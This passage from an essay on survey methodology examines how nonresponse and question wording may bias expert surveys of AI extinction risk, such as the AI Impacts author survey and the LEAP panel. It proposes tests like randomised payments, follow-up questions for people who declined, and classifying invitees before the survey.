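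Nobody can give a probability below 0% or above 100%, which limits how far non-respondents could have moved the mean. The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors developed this kind of worst-case bound. The 15% who responded gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a mean probability of 16.2%. If every non-respondent would have answered 0%, the mean for everyone invited would be 2.4% (0.15 × 16.2%). If they would all have answered 100%, it would be about 87%. So participation bias among the invited authors can't have exaggerated the mean more than about sevenfold (1/0.15). For a panel with 7% uptake, the limit is about fourteenfold. These limits don't cover people the organisers never listed.

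Bethlehem gives a different limit, based on how much answers vary. The largest possible bias is the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by √(1/*m* − 1), where *m* is the response rate. The limit is 0.8 standard deviations at a response rate of 60%, which is typical of official Dutch surveys, and 2.4 at 15%. For a 2006 Dutch web survey that was open to anyone, the limit was 8.6 standard deviations even though about 170,000 people filled it in, because they were only 1.3% of the adult population.

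In the 2023 survey, answers on extinction or severe disempowerment had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If answers across the whole population varied as much, the bias could be at most about 55 points, more than three times the mean. It could be that large only if all respondents gave one answer and all nonrespondents gave another, whereas the respondents' answers ranged widely. Nobody knows how strongly people's answers correlate with their probability of responding, but milder assumptions give a much smaller bias. If the correlation were 0.2 and the probabilities of responding had a standard deviation half their average, the bias would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 23 = 2.3 points, and the true mean would be about 14% instead of 16%.

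The published median for the question about extremely bad outcomes is 5%. The true median among everyone invited would be lower if people who would give at least 5% were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would give less, with response rates of about 17% and 12%. A difference of that size is plausible, since industry staff responded only 61% as often as the average author.

The opposite error would need slightly stronger selection. About 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. For the true median to be 10% or more, people who would give less than 10% would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to respond as the rest. Between these two limits, the population's median stays at 5% or a little above.

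The ratio of 1.4 isn't directly comparable with the estimated 2.4 for experts with EA ties on LEAP, because those experts are a minority who may care a lot about the subject. The 1.4 would have to hold between two roughly equal halves of the field. Many people in the upper half merely think 5% or 10% sounds about right, which gives them little reason to answer a vague email more readily than someone whose estimate is 2%. AI Impacts similarly argues that respondents who had barely thought about the subject can't have joined out of alarm. A ratio of 1.4 across the whole field is therefore rather unlikely, though convinced sceptics staying away could still produce one.

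### Selection compared with wording

Changing the form of a question can move answers much further than any of this. The most extreme example is a Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which college graduates gave a median answer of 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference. The group with the lower median had to write its answers as "1 in X" after reading examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike.

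Accounts differ on what the participants were asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the question as human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues describe it as existential risk from AI. The participants were graduates, not AI researchers or superforecasters. One reader of the tournament results imagined the new format lowering superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold. Those reductions would be smaller than the graduates' but would still greatly lower the published risk estimates.

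The lower answer is not necessarily the better one. The "1 in X" version changed the response format and also added examples, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the drop. A person who has just read that lightning kills 1 in 300,000 may choose a number near that scale for anything that sounds rare. AI Impacts notes that it knows of only one study that found an effect this large, and that even if others confirm it, the lower numbers need not be more reliable.

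There is direct evidence that AI researchers are sensitive to wording too, though on a much smaller scale. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since an extremely bad outcome would presumably include both extinction and severe disempowerment. For the first question, respondents also had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their answers. Selection can't explain the difference, because both questions went to people from the same pool of respondents. A more plausible reason is that respondents divided 100% among five outcomes for the first question but gave a single probability for the second.

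Going from 9% to 16.2% multiplies the mean by 1.8. For the mean to rise by the same factor in the invented field, worried experts would have to be about five times as likely to respond as everyone else. Yet both questions had a median of 5%.

Forecasts of dates differ even more. In the same survey, the year given for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the year for every occupation was 2116. The two milestones are close in meaning, though Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may have understood them differently.

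LEAP's scenario question asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The institute first reported the average answers, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, as probabilities. But an expert would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow". A co-author of the LEAP report defended treating the answers as probabilities, but the institute later changed the wording.

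An overall figure of 4% to 8% for a catastrophe by 2100, calculated by treating those shares as probabilities, is therefore less reliable than it looks. The median expert's overall estimate probably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress.

Selection still matters even if wording effects are large. If a new format divided everyone's answer by 100, the invented field's true mean would be 0.078% and the tilted panel's would be 0.106%, still about a third too high. Organisers can measure wording effects fairly easily by giving different versions to random halves of a panel, and the LEAP co-author says the institute is running such tests. Selection is harder to measure because that requires answers from people who didn't take part.

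### Paying some invitees more

If an organiser offers different payments to randomly chosen groups of invitees, the groups should have the same opinions on average before anyone responds. Any large difference in their answers must come from who chose to respond, unless the payment itself changes what people say.

The experiment by Dutz and colleagues shows the value and the dangers of this test. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of adults for a survey about work during the 2020 lockdown and randomly varied the payment. It also linked the sample to administrative records, so the researchers knew how the people who never responded were faring. Answers differed substantially between payment groups, and the records confirmed that participants and non-participants were quite different, which an analyst with only the survey data could not have seen.

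Raising the payment increased both the response rate and the bias, because the extra participants differed even more from non-participants than people who took part for the lower payment did. Adjusting for observable characteristics did little to help, and some common reweighting methods increased the bias. This is a concern for LEAP's organisers, who rely on raking, although they also weight by EA ties.

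A survey of AI authors could test for selective participation by offering some invitees $500 instead of $50. Suppose the larger payment raised the response rate from 15% to 40% and lowered the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 5% from 58% to 52%. About 48% of the additional respondents would then have given at least 5%. If the remaining 60% of invitees resembled those additional respondents, the share among all invitees would be very close to 50%, and the median would be close to falling below 5%.

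That last step could easily be wrong, as the Norwegian survey shows. The people who answer for $500 may be students who need the money, while the professors who ignore any sum may have different views. A payment test can detect bias, but estimating its size requires an assumption about the people who declined every payment offered. Finding no difference between payment levels would be even weaker evidence, because sceptics who object to the whole exercise might refuse both sums.

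AI Impacts' 2023 pilot, which offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, was a small version of this experiment, probably too small to show much about opinions. If 150 people in the paid group and 80 in the unpaid group had responded, the share giving at least 5% could have differed by as much as 14 points between the groups by chance alone. The organisers also later offered the payment to the unpaid group, so only the answers that group gave before the offer are useful for the comparison.

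### Comparing early and late respondents

Organisers can also compare people who respond to the first invitation with those who need several reminders. If the late respondents are less worried, the people who never respond may be less worried still. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024), which studies the gender gap in entrepreneurship, develops a correction that uses only respondents' data. AI Impacts could easily try something similar by sorting the answers to its 2023 survey by date. It sent most of the invitations on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd.

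Treating people who never respond as extreme versions of late respondents could be misleading. Someone who answers the fourth reminder may have been travelling when the first email arrived, but such a person's answer contains no information about a sceptic who deleted all five emails on principle.

In a Norwegian survey, reminders and higher payments changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation but thought the payment too low from people who never saw it. One group had better labour-market outcomes than participants and the other had worse, so an analyst who looked only at reminders could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who looked only at payments. The same could happen in an AI survey with both kinds of non-respondent.

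Pressing people to answer may also lower the quality of their answers. The National Research Council describes research by Fricker and Tourangeau that suggested this effect in two American household surveys, and adds that extraordinary efforts to raise response rates may even increase bias on some questions. Tired researchers who give in to a fourth reminder might type 5% without thinking, so the median among late respondents could match the early median even if the two groups' considered views differed.

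### Asking decliners one question

Few people who ignore a 16-minute survey would object to a ten-second question. An organiser could ask a random sample of non-respondents whether they think the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is below 5%, 5% or above, or impossible to put a number on. The main survey would need to include the same question, because a change of wording could by itself produce different answers.

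This would estimate the share of non-respondents to the author survey who give extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among respondents, that share was 58%. If it is under about 49% among non-respondents, the median for everyone invited falls below 5%. Roughly 250 answers would usually be enough to tell 58% from 49%. The results would also finally include the sceptics who think the question has no meaning.

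People would see the subject of a one-question follow-up before deciding whether to reply, whereas AI Impacts could leave extinction out of its invitation. If 20% of the decliners answered, the organiser would have the same problem with the other 80%, and the answers might lean towards people with strong feelings on either side. The link for decliners that AI Impacts tried in 2024 drew only twelve answers, so a follow-up would need personal emails and perhaps a small payment.

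### Recording public opinions before sending invitations

Bethlehem's formula depends on the relationship between people's opinions and their willingness to respond, so the most direct test is to classify invitees by opinion before the survey and compare the groups' response rates after it closes. Two people working separately could read each invitee's public statements, papers and interviews, and classify the person as worried, sceptical or undeclared.

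Respondents' descriptions of themselves could reveal EA ties that stayed hidden among nonrespondents, which may have affected LEAP's count of those ties. Classifying people before inviting them avoids this problem.

An organiser could identify some of the worried invitees by checking for their names on a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sceptics would be harder to identify because few people sign statements saying that a danger is negligible, and a quick search would miss many of them.

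The greater difficulty is that most researchers have never commented publicly on AI catastrophe. Suppose 300 of the 18,459 authors whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 had signed the statement and 30% of them responded, twice the overall rate. Signatories would then make up 1.6% of the authors reached and 3.2% of the respondents, which would barely change the median. Selection among the thousands of researchers who haven't commented could matter far more, and this test can't detect it. Public opinions may also differ from private ones, especially among company staff whose employers restrict what they say.

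An organiser could combine this method with randomly assigned payments. If publicly sceptical researchers seldom responded for $50 but responded as often as worried ones for $500, the organiser would know that higher payments can recruit the missing sceptics. If the sceptics seldom responded to either offer, raising the payment would improve the response rate without correcting the panel's balance.
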